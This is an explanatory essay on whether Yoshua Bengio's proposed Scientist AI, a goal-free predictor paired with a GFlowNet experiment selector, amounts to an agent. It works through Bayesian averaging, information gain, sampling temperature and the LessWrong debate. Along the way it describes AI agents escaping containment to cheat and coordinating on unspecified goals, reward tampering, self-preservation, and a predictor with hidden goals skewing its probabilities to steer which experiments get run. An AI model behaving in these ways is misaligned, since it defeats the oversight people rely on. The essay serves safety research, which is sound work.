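# Does choosing experiments turn Scientist AI into an agent? The proponents' replies and their critics

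## The Scientist AI proposal and the objection to it

Scientist AI is a proposed type of artificial intelligence that would explain the world and estimate how likely things are, without pursuing goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who helped found modern deep learning, published the design with twelve co-authors in February 2025. LawZero, the nonprofit he launched four months later, is developing it. Bengio and his colleagues offer it as an alternative to AI agents, which observe their surroundings and act on them to achieve goals.

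Scientists run experiments as well as explain, so the design includes a part that chooses the next experiment. Critics argue that a predictor combined with this part is effectively an agent. The strength of this "hidden-agent objection" depends on how the design works.

### Why anyone would want a predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, trace the danger of AI agents to the way companies train them. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text that people wrote with goals in mind, so the model can pick up those goals. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model by trial and error until it earns high reward. A capable enough system can earn reward in ways nobody wanted, for instance by taking control of the reward mechanism. Staying switched on and gaining resources usually help an agent reach its final goal, whatever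 that goal is. Researchers call these instrumental goals, and because of them the authors expect trouble even from agents with harmless instructions.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a September 2026 blog post, applies the same diagnosis to recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and coordinated on goals that nobody had specified, including cyberattacks. According to the post, a system is goal-seeking when training has led it to compute the effects of its actions and select those that lead to certain goals. Critics can apply that definition to his own proposal, since choosing an experiment also involves computing effects and selecting among them.

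The 2025 Scientist AI proposal is for an AI that understands the world but has no goals. Its proponents want the system to speed up research, screen the actions of other AI systems, and help people find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligence.

### The world model and the predictor

A world model generates theories that would explain the data. Each theory consists of statements, in ordinary or formal language, about what causes what. The predictor, which the 2025 paper calls the inference machine, uses these theories to answer questions. It takes a question X, with any context, and a candidate answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. It calculates this by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to those better supported by the data.

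The weights come from Bayes' rule. Suppose a greenhouse plant has wilted and there are only two theories to consider, that the soil is too dry or that a fungus is attacking the roots.

The *prior* is the weight of a theory before anyone looks at the data. Bengio and colleagues tie it to simplicity, so each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior. If the fungus theory takes two bits more than the dry soil theory, dry soil starts at 0.8 and fungus at 0.2. The *likelihood* is the probability of the actual data if the theory is true. Suppose the leaves have dark spots, which would appear one time in ten with dry soil and six times in ten with fungus. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.08 for dry soil and 0.12 for fungus. Rescaling these to add up to one gives the *posterior*, 0.4 for dry soil and 0.6 for fungus, so the more complex theory is now more probable.

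Now let X be "someone waters the plant today" and Y "the plant recovers within a week". If recovery has probability 0.9 with dry soil and 0.2 with fungus, the predictor should return

P(Y | X) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48.

A system that used only its leading theory would answer 0.2. The difference matters little for a plant, but the proponents are concerned with cases where two theories explain the data equally well and only one implies that an action will do harm. Averaging takes that possible harm into account, while a system that used a single theory might miss it.

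Nobody can list every theory about the real world, so in practice the predictor would be a neural network that approximates the average. It could learn largely from synthetic examples generated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues compare this with Go, whose nine rules fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large network. A compact world model corresponds to the rules, and the predictor corresponds to the network that has to learn what follows from them.

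Much of the safety case depends on the predictor having little freedom in how it answers. Each consistent question has one correct probability, so a perfectly trained predictor could not shift its answer toward a preferred outcome, though the proponents acknowledge that real training is imperfect. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions. The design treats "someone wrote that X" and "X is true" as separate statements, so that the predictor can learn from human text without repeating what humans would say.

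Using the system for research requires a component that selects experiments, which the 2025 paper calls the experiment generator. It would be a GFlowNet, a neural network that samples objects in proportion to a score, and it would favour experiments with high information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty about which theory is true. People then run or simulate the experiment, the result is added to the data, the posterior is updated, and the cycle repeats. In the greenhouse example, watering the plant is both a treatment and a reasonably informative experiment, because a recovery would raise the probability of the dry-soil theory from 0.4 to 0.75.

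### The loop as an agent

The same cycle can be described without the words "predictor" and "selector". A model forecasts the outcome of each available action, such as watering a plant, digging up its roots or leaving it alone. A score ranks the forecasts by how informative each outcome would be, and a search picks an action that scores well. Somebody carries out the action, which changes the world, and the outcome becomes data that improves the model for the next round.

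That is the usual description of a model-based agent, which plans with an explicit model of its environment. A chess program that searches through possible moves is a familiar example. Bengio and colleagues use it to illustrate explicit planning, and they call a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A system that chooses experiments has the same parts, with "learning which theory is true" in place of "winning".

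The obvious replies to this objection answer less of it than they seem to. Having a person carry out the experiments is a limited safeguard, because an adviser whose advice people routinely follow can steer events without acting itself, and human review weakens as proposals become too many or too technical to check. Building the selector without reinforcement learning doesn't settle the matter either, since a chess program that only searches also does without it and still selects moves that lead toward a win. Sampling experiments instead of always taking the top-scoring one loosens the selection somewhat, but higher-scoring experiments are still chosen more often.

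The 2025 paper gives reasons to doubt that pursuing knowledge is harmless. It lists knowledge of one's environment, together with control over it, among the instrumental goals that make agents dangerous. It also warns that a system maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable. It raises the problem for experiments too, where the AI might tamper with the sources of its information gain, and proposes excluding such tampering from the scope of the experiment.

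The same authors describe how a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, on purpose or by accident. The user would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, use outside code to carry out each answer, and include the new observations in the next question. The research cycle works much like this, except that new observations go into the dataset instead of the next question. It is hard to see why that difference should determine whether the loop as a whole pursues a goal.

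A commenter on the post of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers debate, also uses chess to make this point. One could easily train a model that merely classifies chess moves by quality. The commenter argues that it becomes an agent only because somebody labels its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications". A language model likewise "merely" predicts the next piece of text. So we learn very little from the fact that a system can be described as something other than an agent.

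The loop can be an agent without being dangerous. Agency comes in degrees, as Bengio and colleagues stress, and a loop that can only water plants or dig them up can do little harm. The risk grows as the predictor improves and the loop can choose from a wider range of experiments.

### Two different charges

People who press the objection can mean either of two things, and a good reply to one may not touch the other.

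They may mean that the pair is an agent *by construction*. On this reading, the predictor returns 0.48 because that is the right number, and it has no preferences about plants or anything else. The goal-seeking comes from combining forecast, score, search and execution, which together push the world toward states in which the data separate the theories better. Proving that the predictor is honest doesn't answer this objection and may even strengthen it, since accurate forecasts make the loop more effective at whatever its score rewards.

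Critics may instead mean that the predictor itself has acquired goals in training, and that the selector gives it a way to act on them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not be detectable in what the system states. If a predictor had a hidden goal that would benefit from someone digging up the roots, it could promote digging without arguing for it. It could return probabilities that make digging look like the more informative test, and the selector would then tend to propose it. On its own, a dishonest predictor can influence actions only through whoever happens to read its answers, whereas a selector routinely turns its distortions into proposed actions.

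Whether the pair is an agent by construction depends on how its parts fit together and on what "agent" means, so people can answer that question without inspecting the neural network. To judge whether the predictor has acquired goals, they need evidence about what its training tends to produce. Overseers can read the selector's score and object to it because the designers wrote it down, but an acquired goal is one that nobody chose and that may be impossible to find.

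The distinction is not perfectly clear. The LessWrong commenter also suggests that a powerful system that forms hypotheses about the world will probably form some about itself, and that the equivalent of persistent goals could arise from any mismatch between its world model and reality. This could happen without hidden goals or inaccurate predictions. The claim is about the predictor, but a proof of honesty might not answer it.

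### From the oracle debate to LawZero

Researchers were arguing about question-answering machines long before 2025. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed methods for controlling an oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

*Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* recounts a related dispute that began the same year. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for neglecting the distinction between tools and agents. He thought tools should be the default picture of how general AI would work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied that tool AI was far from trivial and was not obviously the way general AI would or should develop. Gwern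 went further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents would be more intelligent and more valuable than tools because all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. *Tools want to become agents* argues more briefly that a tool asked for the best plan within your resources may well recommend using your most powerful resource, the AI itself.

In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) start from the problem that a perfectly boxed AI can still affect the world, though only through its answers. They make the pessimistic assumption that the oracle is already a reward-maximising agent with the goal of escaping, and look for ways to get useful answers from it anyway. Bengio and colleagues (2026) draw on this oracle literature but want to intervene earlier, by training a system that is highly unlikely to develop preferences.

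LawZero opened on 3 June 2025, after incubation at Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio had founded. LawZero (2025) said it was founded in response to evidence that frontier models were developing deception and self-preservation. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported $30 million from backers including one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisations and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It also described a team of more than 15 researchers who initially aimed to build a guardrail for AI agents. In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year because of his latest research.

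In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues followed with a formal argument, proving that, under stated assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor. They specify one major step, converting raw text into a suitable dataset, only as a list of requirements, so the system remains partly a plan. They also don't address the safety of agentic systems built on top of the predictor. LawZero (2026) repeated that limit when it announced the paper and said it was researching such systems. Even if the proof holds, it answers the objection about acquired goals but leaves open whether the pair is an agent by construction.

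### The replies

Advocates of Scientist AI reject the charge that its construction makes it an agent. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness, and that their design removes the goals. They add that any agency a complete system needs will be in the scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor, where guardrails and people can block a harmful step.

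To address the objection that a predictor could acquire goals, the proponents require consequence-invariance, which means that training never selects a predictor for the effects its answers have once it is in use. They also argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that such predictors are rare to begin with.

Another reply, relevant to both charges, is that users can pose their questions as counterfactual queries that assume the answer will have no effect on the world.

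## How the proposed system would choose experiments

In Scientist AI's research cycle, a selector proposes experiments and people run them. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that this cycle could replace reinforcement-learning agents in scientific discovery. How much the selector differs from those agents depends on the score it learns from and how strongly it favours high-scoring experiments.

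### Scoring an experiment

An experiment can help decide between theories only if they disagree about how it will turn out. Information gain measures that disagreement. For an experiment e with possible outcomes O, it is

gain(e) = H(O | e) − Σ P(T) × H(O | T, e),

where the sum runs over the theories T, and P(T) is the posterior probability of each. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. The formula starts with the uncertainty about the outcome while nobody knows the true theory, and subtracts the average uncertainty that would remain if somebody revealed it. What is left is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which theory is true, and it equals the amount an observer should expect to learn about the theories from the outcome. Statisticians call this the mutual information between theory and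 outcome.

The subtraction matters because an experiment can be unpredictable without being informative. If someone tosses a coin next to the wilted plant from the earlier example, the result is uncertain, but it is equally uncertain under every theory, so the gain is zero.

Suppose two theories are equally likely, and an experiment would succeed with probability 0.9 if one is true and 0.1 if the other is. The overall probability of success is 0.5, so the outcome has one bit of uncertainty. Knowing which theory is true would reduce that to 0.47 bits, so the experiment's expected information gain is 0.53 bits. If the probabilities were instead 0.6 and 0.4, the gain would be only 0.03 bits. A selector that chooses between these two experiments in proportion to their gains would pick the first about 95% of the time.

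In the greenhouse example, where dry soil had probability 0.4 and a root fungus 0.6, watering the plant gains 0.38 bits. If digging up the roots would show for certain whether there is a fungus, digging gains 0.97 bits, all of the initial uncertainty. A proportional selector would then choose digging over watering 72% of the time. The score doesn't account for whether the plant survives. Bengio and colleagues therefore want a guardrail to screen proposed experiments for danger and ethical problems.

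### Training the estimator and the selector

Nobody can list every possible experiment, so the system can't simply score them all and compare. Bengio and colleagues propose training two more neural networks. An estimator learns to predict the information gain of an experiment from its description, and the selector learns to generate experiments using the estimator's scores. The estimator learns from synthetic data, which the system produces as follows:

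1. An exploratory version of the current selector proposes a candidate experiment. "Exploratory" means that it sometimes makes choices the selector doesn't yet favour.
2. Scientist AI samples a theory relevant to that experiment from the posterior.
3. It samples an outcome, on the supposition that the theory is true and that somebody runs the experiment.
4. It computes the probabilities needed for the mutual information formula. The logarithm of their ratio becomes the number that the estimator should have predicted for this experiment.

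The ratio in the last step is the outcome's probability under the sampled theory divided by its overall probability. In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, a success under the first theory gives log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and a failure gives log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. A single target can therefore be far from the true gain, but successes are nine times as common as failures under this theory, so the weighted average is 0.53 bits. A network fitted to many such targets with a squared-error loss learns the average.

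The estimator saves a great deal of computation because it scores an experiment in one pass through a network. Otherwise, the system would have to sample many combinations of theory and outcome for each score. The designers can use the estimator's scores to train the selector as a GFlowNet.

A GFlowNet builds an object in steps and learns how often to take each step. Suppose it describes a greenhouse experiment by choosing first whether to treat the soil or the leaves, and then which treatment to use. Two soil treatments score 0.3 and 0.1, and the only leaf treatment scores 0.6. The network should choose soil with probability 0.4, because the soil treatments have 0.4 of the total score of 1.0. It should then choose the higher-scoring soil treatment three times in four, which gives that treatment an overall probability of 0.3, in proportion to its score.

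Real networks have to learn these probabilities without seeing the whole tree. One common training method, called trajectory balance, has the network minimise

(log [Z × P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … ÷ score])²,

where Z is the network's own estimate of the total score. This form applies when only one sequence of steps leads to each object. For the better soil treatment the bracket is 1 × 0.4 × 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 1, whose logarithm is zero, so there is nothing left to correct. If the expression is zero for every object, the network samples exactly in proportion to the scores.

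This training involves no real experiments. Scientist AI supplies the theories, outcomes and probabilities, so the selector inherits any errors the predictor makes about what an experiment would show. The score also covers only the next experiment, so the procedure does not reward an experiment that reveals little now but would make later ones more informative. In this respect the selector is like a chess program that looks one move ahead, which makes it a weaker planner than most of the agents that worry Bengio and colleagues. Designers could remove this limit by scoring whole series of experiments.

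### Sampling and maximising

Defenders of the design can reply that a GFlowNet spreads its choices over many good experiments rather than searching for the single best one, which seems milder than maximising. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for finding cancer drugs, draws the same contrast between reinforcement learning, which tends to settle on a few high-scoring molecules, and GFlowNets, which sample across the range of acceptable ones. Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022) argue in *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets* that a varied set of candidates is more likely to include a drug that works in the end, because early tests are unreliable.

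The difference between sampling and maximising can be large. Suppose that 1,000 acceptable experiments would each gain 0.1 bits of information and one unacceptable experiment would gain 1 bit. A maximiser would always pick the unacceptable experiment, while sampling in proportion to information gain would pick it with probability 1 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1 + 1), or about 1%. It's realistic for the unacceptable experiment to be the most informative, because ethical rules often forbid the most direct test. For example, infecting people without their consent would answer many questions about a disease faster than observing patients.

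Information gain is also limited, because an outcome can't remove more uncertainty than there is. An experiment can gain at most one bit with two theories, and about ten bits with a thousand equally likely theories. The system would choose even a ten-bit experiment only 9% of the time among the same 1,000 alternatives.

But the chance is as low as 1% because there are so many acceptable alternatives. If there were ten, proportional sampling would choose the one-bit unacceptable experiment half the time. The 1% also applies only to a single draw. A selector that makes 100 independent proposals over a project has a 63% chance of proposing the unacceptable experiment at least once.

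A bigger problem is that the 2025 design doesn't commit to choosing experiments in strict proportion to their scores. Bengio and colleagues say only that the selector would sample experiments "with probability that increases with the information gain". A selector that first raises every score to some power also fits that description. Squaring the scores in the example increases the chance of the unacceptable experiment from 1% to 9%. Cubing them increases it to 50%, and the fourth power to 91%. With a high enough power, the selector is effectively a maximiser.

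Researchers often call this adjustment lowering the sampler's "temperature". Bengio and colleagues note that changing the temperature can turn GFlowNets into approximate optimisers. They consider this useful for finding good explanations when the predictor needs to reason for longer about a question, but the same adjustment can also be applied to a selector. They acknowledge that if somebody asks the system for plans of action, sampling high-probability ones might mimic reward maximisation and bring back similar vulnerabilities. They hope to prevent this with counterfactual queries and guardrails, so they don't rely on sampling alone for safety.

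There are practical reasons to sharpen the sampler. In *BatchGFN*, Malik, Lahlou and colleagues (2023), including Yoshua Bengio, trained a GFlowNet to choose batches of data points for people to label, using information gain as the score. This is a small version of the selector's task. Sampling in proportion to the score worked as intended in a toy problem. To get highly informative batches, however, the team replaced the information gain I with exp(I/T), where T is the temperature, and found that lower temperatures gave better batches. At the temperature of 0.01 used in one experiment, the sampler would choose the unacceptable option in the example above practically every time.

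To test how well a model learned from the chosen batches, the team also sampled 20 batches from the GFlowNet and kept the one with the highest score. The results matched those of BatchBALD, an algorithm that greedily maximises the same information score. Even if every draw were strictly proportional, keeping the best of 20 would raise the chance of the unacceptable experiment from 1% to 18%. Very low temperatures made training unstable, which limited the sharpening.

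Drug designers face the same pressure. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) compared several molecule generators and found that GFlowNets produce diverse molecules but can need more evaluations to find good ones. Its authors want results that are optimised as well as diverse, and a laboratory that pays for each experiment would probably want the same.

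It is also doubtful that a GFlowNet is an alternative to reinforcement learning. Jain and colleagues observe that when a network builds sequences by adding one element at a time, an early GFlowNet training objective is equivalent to soft Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that rewards both high scores and varied behaviour. According to *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024), later work established similar equivalences for other GFlowNet objectives, given suitable corrections to the reward.

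The equivalence doesn't make the selector as dangerous as an agent that learns by acting in the world. During training, its actions are steps in writing down an experiment, and its reward comes from an estimator on the same computer. It gets no reward for what happens when people run the experiment, although the results do change the data and therefore later scores. The proponents make a stronger case by pointing to this difference than by pointing to the absence of reinforcement learning.

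Sampling makes the selector less extreme without changing what it favours. The size of this effect depends on the temperature, the number of draws and the supply of acceptable alternatives. Overseers can inspect and fix at least the temperature and the number of draws.

### What GFlowNet selectors have done so far

Jain and colleagues tested an early research loop that used a GFlowNet to select experiments. They looked for antimicrobial peptides, which are short proteins that kill microbes. The search began with 3,219 peptides known to work and 4,611 not known to work. In each of ten rounds, a model learned to predict how well a peptide would work and how uncertain that prediction was. A GFlowNet then built 1,000 new peptides, one amino acid at a time. A classifier trained on separate data evaluated them in place of a laboratory, and its results were added to the data for the next round.

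The score was the predicted activity plus a tenth of the uncertainty, so this selector mainly favored peptides predicted to work and gave little weight to information. The team also departed from strictly proportional sampling by cubing the scores, drawing five times as many candidates as they needed, and keeping those with the highest predicted scores. In the example with 1,001 experiments, cubing the scores and keeping the best of five draws would select the unacceptable experiment 97% of the time.

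The table gives their results for the 100 best peptides from each method. Diversity is the average distance between the chosen peptides, and novelty is the distance to the nearest peptide in the starting data. The plain GFlowNet was trained without the uncertainty estimates or examples from past data. DynaPPO is a reinforcement-learning method with a penalty to encourage exploration.

| Method | Activity score | Diversity | Novelty |
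|---|---|---|---|
| Full GFlowNet method | 0.932 | 22.3 | 28.4 |
| Plain GFlowNet | 0.868 | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| DynaPPO | 0.938 | 12.1 | 9.3 |

The full method nearly matched DynaPPO, a reinforcement learning method, on activity, and its candidates were almost twice as diverse. But the plain GFlowNet's candidates were no more diverse than DynaPPO's, so the GFlowNet objective can't by itself explain the difference. Removing only the uncertainty estimates from the full method reduced diversity from 22.3 to 16.4. In another task, with short DNA sequences, the GFlowNet found better candidates than DynaPPO (0.84 against 0.58), but DynaPPO's were slightly more diverse.

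The peptide figures may also depend on the setup. *Improving Generative Flow Networks with Path Regularization* (2022) reports a rerun of the full method with a lower activity score (0.874) and higher diversity (32.0). These experiments partly support the claim that GFlowNets explore more widely, but they don't show that sampling reliably prevents a selector from concentrating on a narrow set of options.

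The GFlowNet did badly on one task, in which Jain and colleagues tried to design brightly fluorescent proteins using a model trained on a limited set of variants of a single protein. In the corrected results they issued after publication, the GFlowNet and DynaPPO both scored 0.05, while COMs, a more conservative method that stays close to known sequences, scored 0.83. Jain and colleagues explain that the model can give some sequences undeservedly high scores, and that the GFlowNet and DynaPPO struggled to find good candidates using those scores.

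Scientist AI's selector would face the same difficulty, because it too learns from an estimate of information gain rather than the true value. If the estimator wrongly gives some strange experiment a very high information gain, a sampler will favour that experiment much as a maximiser would. Most such mistakes would only waste laboratory time. They matter more when the possible experiments include harmful ones, because the selector tends to propose whatever the estimator overrates, whether or not it is safe.

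A more recent system, described in *Why Pool When You Can Flow?* (Zhang, Pandey and Cherkasov, 2025), comes closer to the 2025 design because information gain is a central part of its score. The system helps train a classifier to predict which molecules bind strongly to JAK2, a protein of interest to drug developers. The usual way to choose training molecules is to calculate the information gain of every molecule in a library and label the most informative ones. This system instead uses a GFlowNet to build informative molecules by adding atoms and bonds. Its score multiplies the information gain by several measures of whether a molecule would make a plausible drug.

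They first tried the method on a small grid, where they could see what the network had learned. Early in training, its paths ended all over the grid. After 2,000 practice runs, the paths converged on the regions with the highest information gain, even though nobody had given the network their locations.

In the JAK2 task, Zhang and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted binders that are real with the share of real binders that the classifier finds, and has a maximum of 1. The GFlowNet method peaked at 0.30 after about 1.74 million classifier evaluations, while scoring the whole library peaked at 0.32 after 12.2 million. The time saving was smaller, at 12.5% for a library of 12 million molecules, but they estimate that the method would be 2.5 times as fast with 50 million. They caution that a poor classifier would misdirect the GFlowNet, and that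 a badly balanced score could produce uninformative or chemically impossible molecules.

Giving such a sampler a different target takes little work. *SyntheMol-RL*, which describes a system for designing antibiotics, took an existing GFlowNet built to find molecules that bind to a protein. It replaced the score with one based on predicted antibacterial activity, solubility, ease of synthesis and molecular weight, and left the other settings at their defaults. A GFlowNet has no built-in preference for knowledge or anything else. A selector that seeks information does so because its designers chose information gain as the score, and someone else could choose a different one.

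These selectors are fairly safe mainly because the range of things they can propose is so narrow. A network that only adds amino acids or atoms can propose a useless molecule, or perhaps a toxic one, but it can't propose deceiving a patient or tampering with the software that measures the results. Lowering the temperature doesn't change that range. A general selector that described experiments in ordinary language would have no such limit.

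Bengio and colleagues point out that most investigations stay within one field, so networks specialised in that field might be enough for now, or could at least assist human researchers. Where a problem needs broader knowledge, they suggest using a more powerful, still non-agentic Scientist AI to train a narrow system that has some of its ability but knows only the relevant science. This would protect people better than proportional sampling does, provided that the experiments the narrow system can propose are also restricted, because a system that knows only biology could still propose a dangerous experiment on a virus.

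### The selector in the 2026 documents

LawZero's more recent accounts of Scientist AI describe its relationship to experiments differently. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview published in March, describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments and a neutral estimator that judges them. According to the overview, the system does not perform experiments or desire new understanding beyond what it can deduce from past data. If two theories explain the data equally well, the system averages over them and has no drive to find an experiment that would tell them apart.

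In the 2025 paper, the selector is meant to find such experiments. The two accounts are compatible only if "Scientist AI" in the overview means the predictor and the explanation generator, and people add the selector for research. That reading makes the claim that Scientist AI has no drive to experiment more plausible, but the claim then doesn't cover the research cycle.

In their formal safety argument of July 2026, Bengio and colleagues include a component called the Explainer, which learns to propose statements that help answer a question. For example, it might sketch a proof to help the predictor judge whether a conjecture is true. This is a search for useful ideas that doesn't require anyone to act in the world. An experiment selector would most naturally belong in the scaffold, outside the component that the safety proof covers.

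## Whether the predictor and the selector together count as an agent

A selector favours some experiments over others, which looks a lot like having a goal. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by arguing that an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence means knowledge and the ability to use it, affordances are the ways a system can act on the world, and goal-directedness means preferring one state of the environment to another, all else being equal. Removing any one of the three would therefore be enough to prevent dangerous agency. Scientist AI is supposed to be intelligent without having goals.

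The argument works for a single system. But two components can together have a property that neither has alone, so the predictor, the selector and the pair each need to be tested separately for agency.

### Applying the three pillars

If training works as intended, the predictor by itself does not count as an agent. It has plenty of intelligence, since that is its purpose, but almost no affordances, because it only returns a number that somebody may or may not read. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained to assign high probability to what was observed is not goal-directed, because that objective follows naturally from making observations. This seems right. Anyone who weighs the evidence about the wilted greenhouse plant correctly will put its chance of recovery after watering at 0.48, however they feel about the plant.

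The selector gets most of its intelligence from the predictor, whose probabilities it learns from, and it can act only by writing proposals. Still, its choices can't be defended, as the classifier's outputs can, by saying that they follow from the data. The data determine that digging up the roots would yield 0.97 bits of information and watering 0.38, but they don't imply that anyone should prefer the option that yields more. The designers added that preference when they chose the score.

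A defender could answer that the selector prefers states of knowledge, whereas the definition is about states of the environment. I doubt this helps much, because the system can't get the knowledge without changing the environment, for example by having a plant pulled out of the ground.

 

When all else is equal, meaning that two experiments have the same cost and side effects, the selector favours the one that separates the theories better. If two experiments are equally informative but one kills the plant, the selector is indifferent between them. It has a preference about information but none about plants, and such a system can destroy a plant without wanting it dead.

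Together, the predictor and selector have the predictor's intelligence, the selector's ranking, and whatever affordances people give them by running the experiments, so all three pillars of agency are present to some degree. Bengio and colleagues list ways to make an agent less dangerous that also apply here, such as narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions and shortening its planning horizon. The selector's horizon is already short. These are good reasons to think the pair is a weak agent, but not reasons to think it isn't an agent.

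An organisation can pursue a goal that its parts don't. *decomposing agency capabilities without desires*, a forum post that predates the current dispute, splits agency into goals, the capacity to implement plans, awareness of the situation, and the capacity to plan, each of which can come from a different party. A publicly traded company gets its goal of maximising shareholder value from its legal form, and it can get its plans from a board or from hired consultants who don't care about the shareholders. In the research cycle, the score supplies the goal, the predictor supplies most of the planning and awareness, and laboratory staff carry out the plans.

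Bengio and colleagues come close to accepting that the predictor and selector together count as an agent when they acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent with repeated questions and some outside code. In the executive summary, they treat this as misuse by bad actors, perhaps for military or economic purposes, and call the result an "unguarded agent". Their remedies are technical guardrails, security around the system, and regulation. But the laboratory's research cycle works in much the same way, so if the misuser's system is an unguarded agent, it is natural to call the laboratory's a guarded one.

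The executive summary also contains a more modest claim, that designing good experiments doesn't require "human-like agency". This is easier to defend, because a selector that plans only one experiment ahead and optimizes only for information is very different from a human agent.

### The exchange on LessWrong

Raymond D, the LessWrong commenter who compared a chess classifier with a chess player, likes the direction of the research but thinks the 2025 paper draws too sharp a line between agents and non-agents (*All of Raymond D's Comments + Replies*).

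Suppose that in the chess case a classifier takes a position and a legal move and returns a rating. A few lines of ordinary code can run it on every legal move and then play the one with the highest rating. The network is unchanged, but the combined system plays chess. Raymond D attributes the difference to labelling the outputs "moves". This slightly understates the change, because something also has to compare the ratings and act on the best one. In Scientist AI's research cycle, the selector does the comparing.

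The chess classifier's rating of "good" has winning built into it, while a probability is arguably neutral. Raymond D's reply to a defender of the paper suggests why this neutrality may not be enough to rule out agency. A system that learns to predict what agents do over long periods will also learn how agents could achieve their goals. Some methods already exploit this, such as the decision transformer, a network that learns from recorded games to predict the next move given the final score. To get it to play well, the user supplies a high score and plays whatever move it predicts.

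In a separate discussion, Raymond D gives an example of how combining a predictor with a selector can go wrong. In a one-step game, a player can either bank one point or take a gamble with a 1% chance of ten points. If the network is asked which move goes with a final score of ten, the right answer is always the gamble. Code that plays this answer will gamble every time and average 0.1 points, when it could have banked one. The prediction was accurate, but the combined system still aimed for ten points. Accurate predictions therefore don't guarantee that a system built on them will behave sensibly or lack a target.

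Another commenter on the post by Bengio and colleagues goes much further, saying that anyone who runs the experiments the system suggests, or acts on its advice in any way, has made it an agent. Someone replies that agency depends on how people train a model, and that nobody is proposing to train this one on the outcomes of its suggested experiments. The second claim is only partly true of the 2025 design, because the results do go into the system's data.

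The fullest answer comes from mattmacdermott, whose user name matches the name of Matt MacDermott, one of the paper's co-authors. They say the paper represents Bengio's views more than their own. Separately, they argue that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. Such an agent has to change its outputs when people change how they will respond, whereas an oracle's outputs depend on a criterion such as truth, which stays the same however people respond.

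Suppose one greenhouse owner waters the plant if its predicted chance of recovery is above 0.3, and another, saving water for hopeless cases, waters only if it is below 0.3. An agent that wanted the plant watered would give the first owner a high number and the second a low one. An honest predictor gives both owners 0.48. They both act on its advice without being steered by it. This seems to me a decisive answer to the claim that acting on advice always creates an agent.

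This argument helps less with the selector, because "dig up the roots" is a proposal and can't be true or false. The facts determine how informative the digging would be, but not whether to propose it. mattmacdermott also concedes that putting an oracle in a scaffolded feedback loop with its environment can in principle "easily produce dangerous agency", much as long-horizon reinforcement learning can. They worry much less about asking an oracle for a plan. The research cycle is a feedback loop, so it belongs with the case that worries them more.

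A further comment in the thread is about people who act on an oracle's answers, for instance by asking what code to put in a robot and then installing it. The greenhouse example suggests that even an oracle trained only for truth could end up exerting pressure on the world, if it is asked "which experiment would tell us most?" and somebody always runs the experiment it names. The pressure would come from the question and the habit of acting on the answers, even if every answer were true.

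Ucar makes a similar point in another discussion, collected in *All of Ediz Ucar's Comments + Replies*, arguing that even a perfect oracle, which is certainly not an agent, could become part of a highly agentic system with some simple scaffolding. Ucar was questioning a claim that developers who avoid reinforcement learning and similar training probably won't get agents for a long time. The AI researcher David Krueger agreed that agents would follow soon after powerful oracles, but pointed out that somebody else would build them. That distinction does more to ease a careful developer's conscience than to protect the public. It also applies poorly to Scientist AI, whose own designers propose the research cycle.

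### A spectrum of training signals

Instead of a line between agents and non-agents, mattmacdermott proposes a spectrum. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when

- it rewards outcomes more directly,
- it measures those outcomes over a longer time,
- the system and the world respond to each other more quickly, and
- more of the world lies between the system and the outcomes.

Some kinds of training are more likely than others to produce an agent. At the top of the scale is a system rewarded according to a company's stock price, taking many actions a second over several years. Any competent system that came out of such training would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Today's reinforcement learning for language models is much lower on the scale, because it rewards outcomes over shorter episodes that are less closely tied to the outside world. At the bottom are systems whose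 training scores their outputs directly and ignores what the outputs cause. An agent could still emerge from this training by accident, mattmacdermott says, but it is much less likely.

The predictor belongs at the bottom. The selector belongs a little higher because its score depends on an experiment's predicted outcome, though that outcome is simulated and only one step away. Both positions are reassuring about what training will produce, but they don't settle what the finished pair will do, because the pair gets feedback from the world after training, when experimental results come in.

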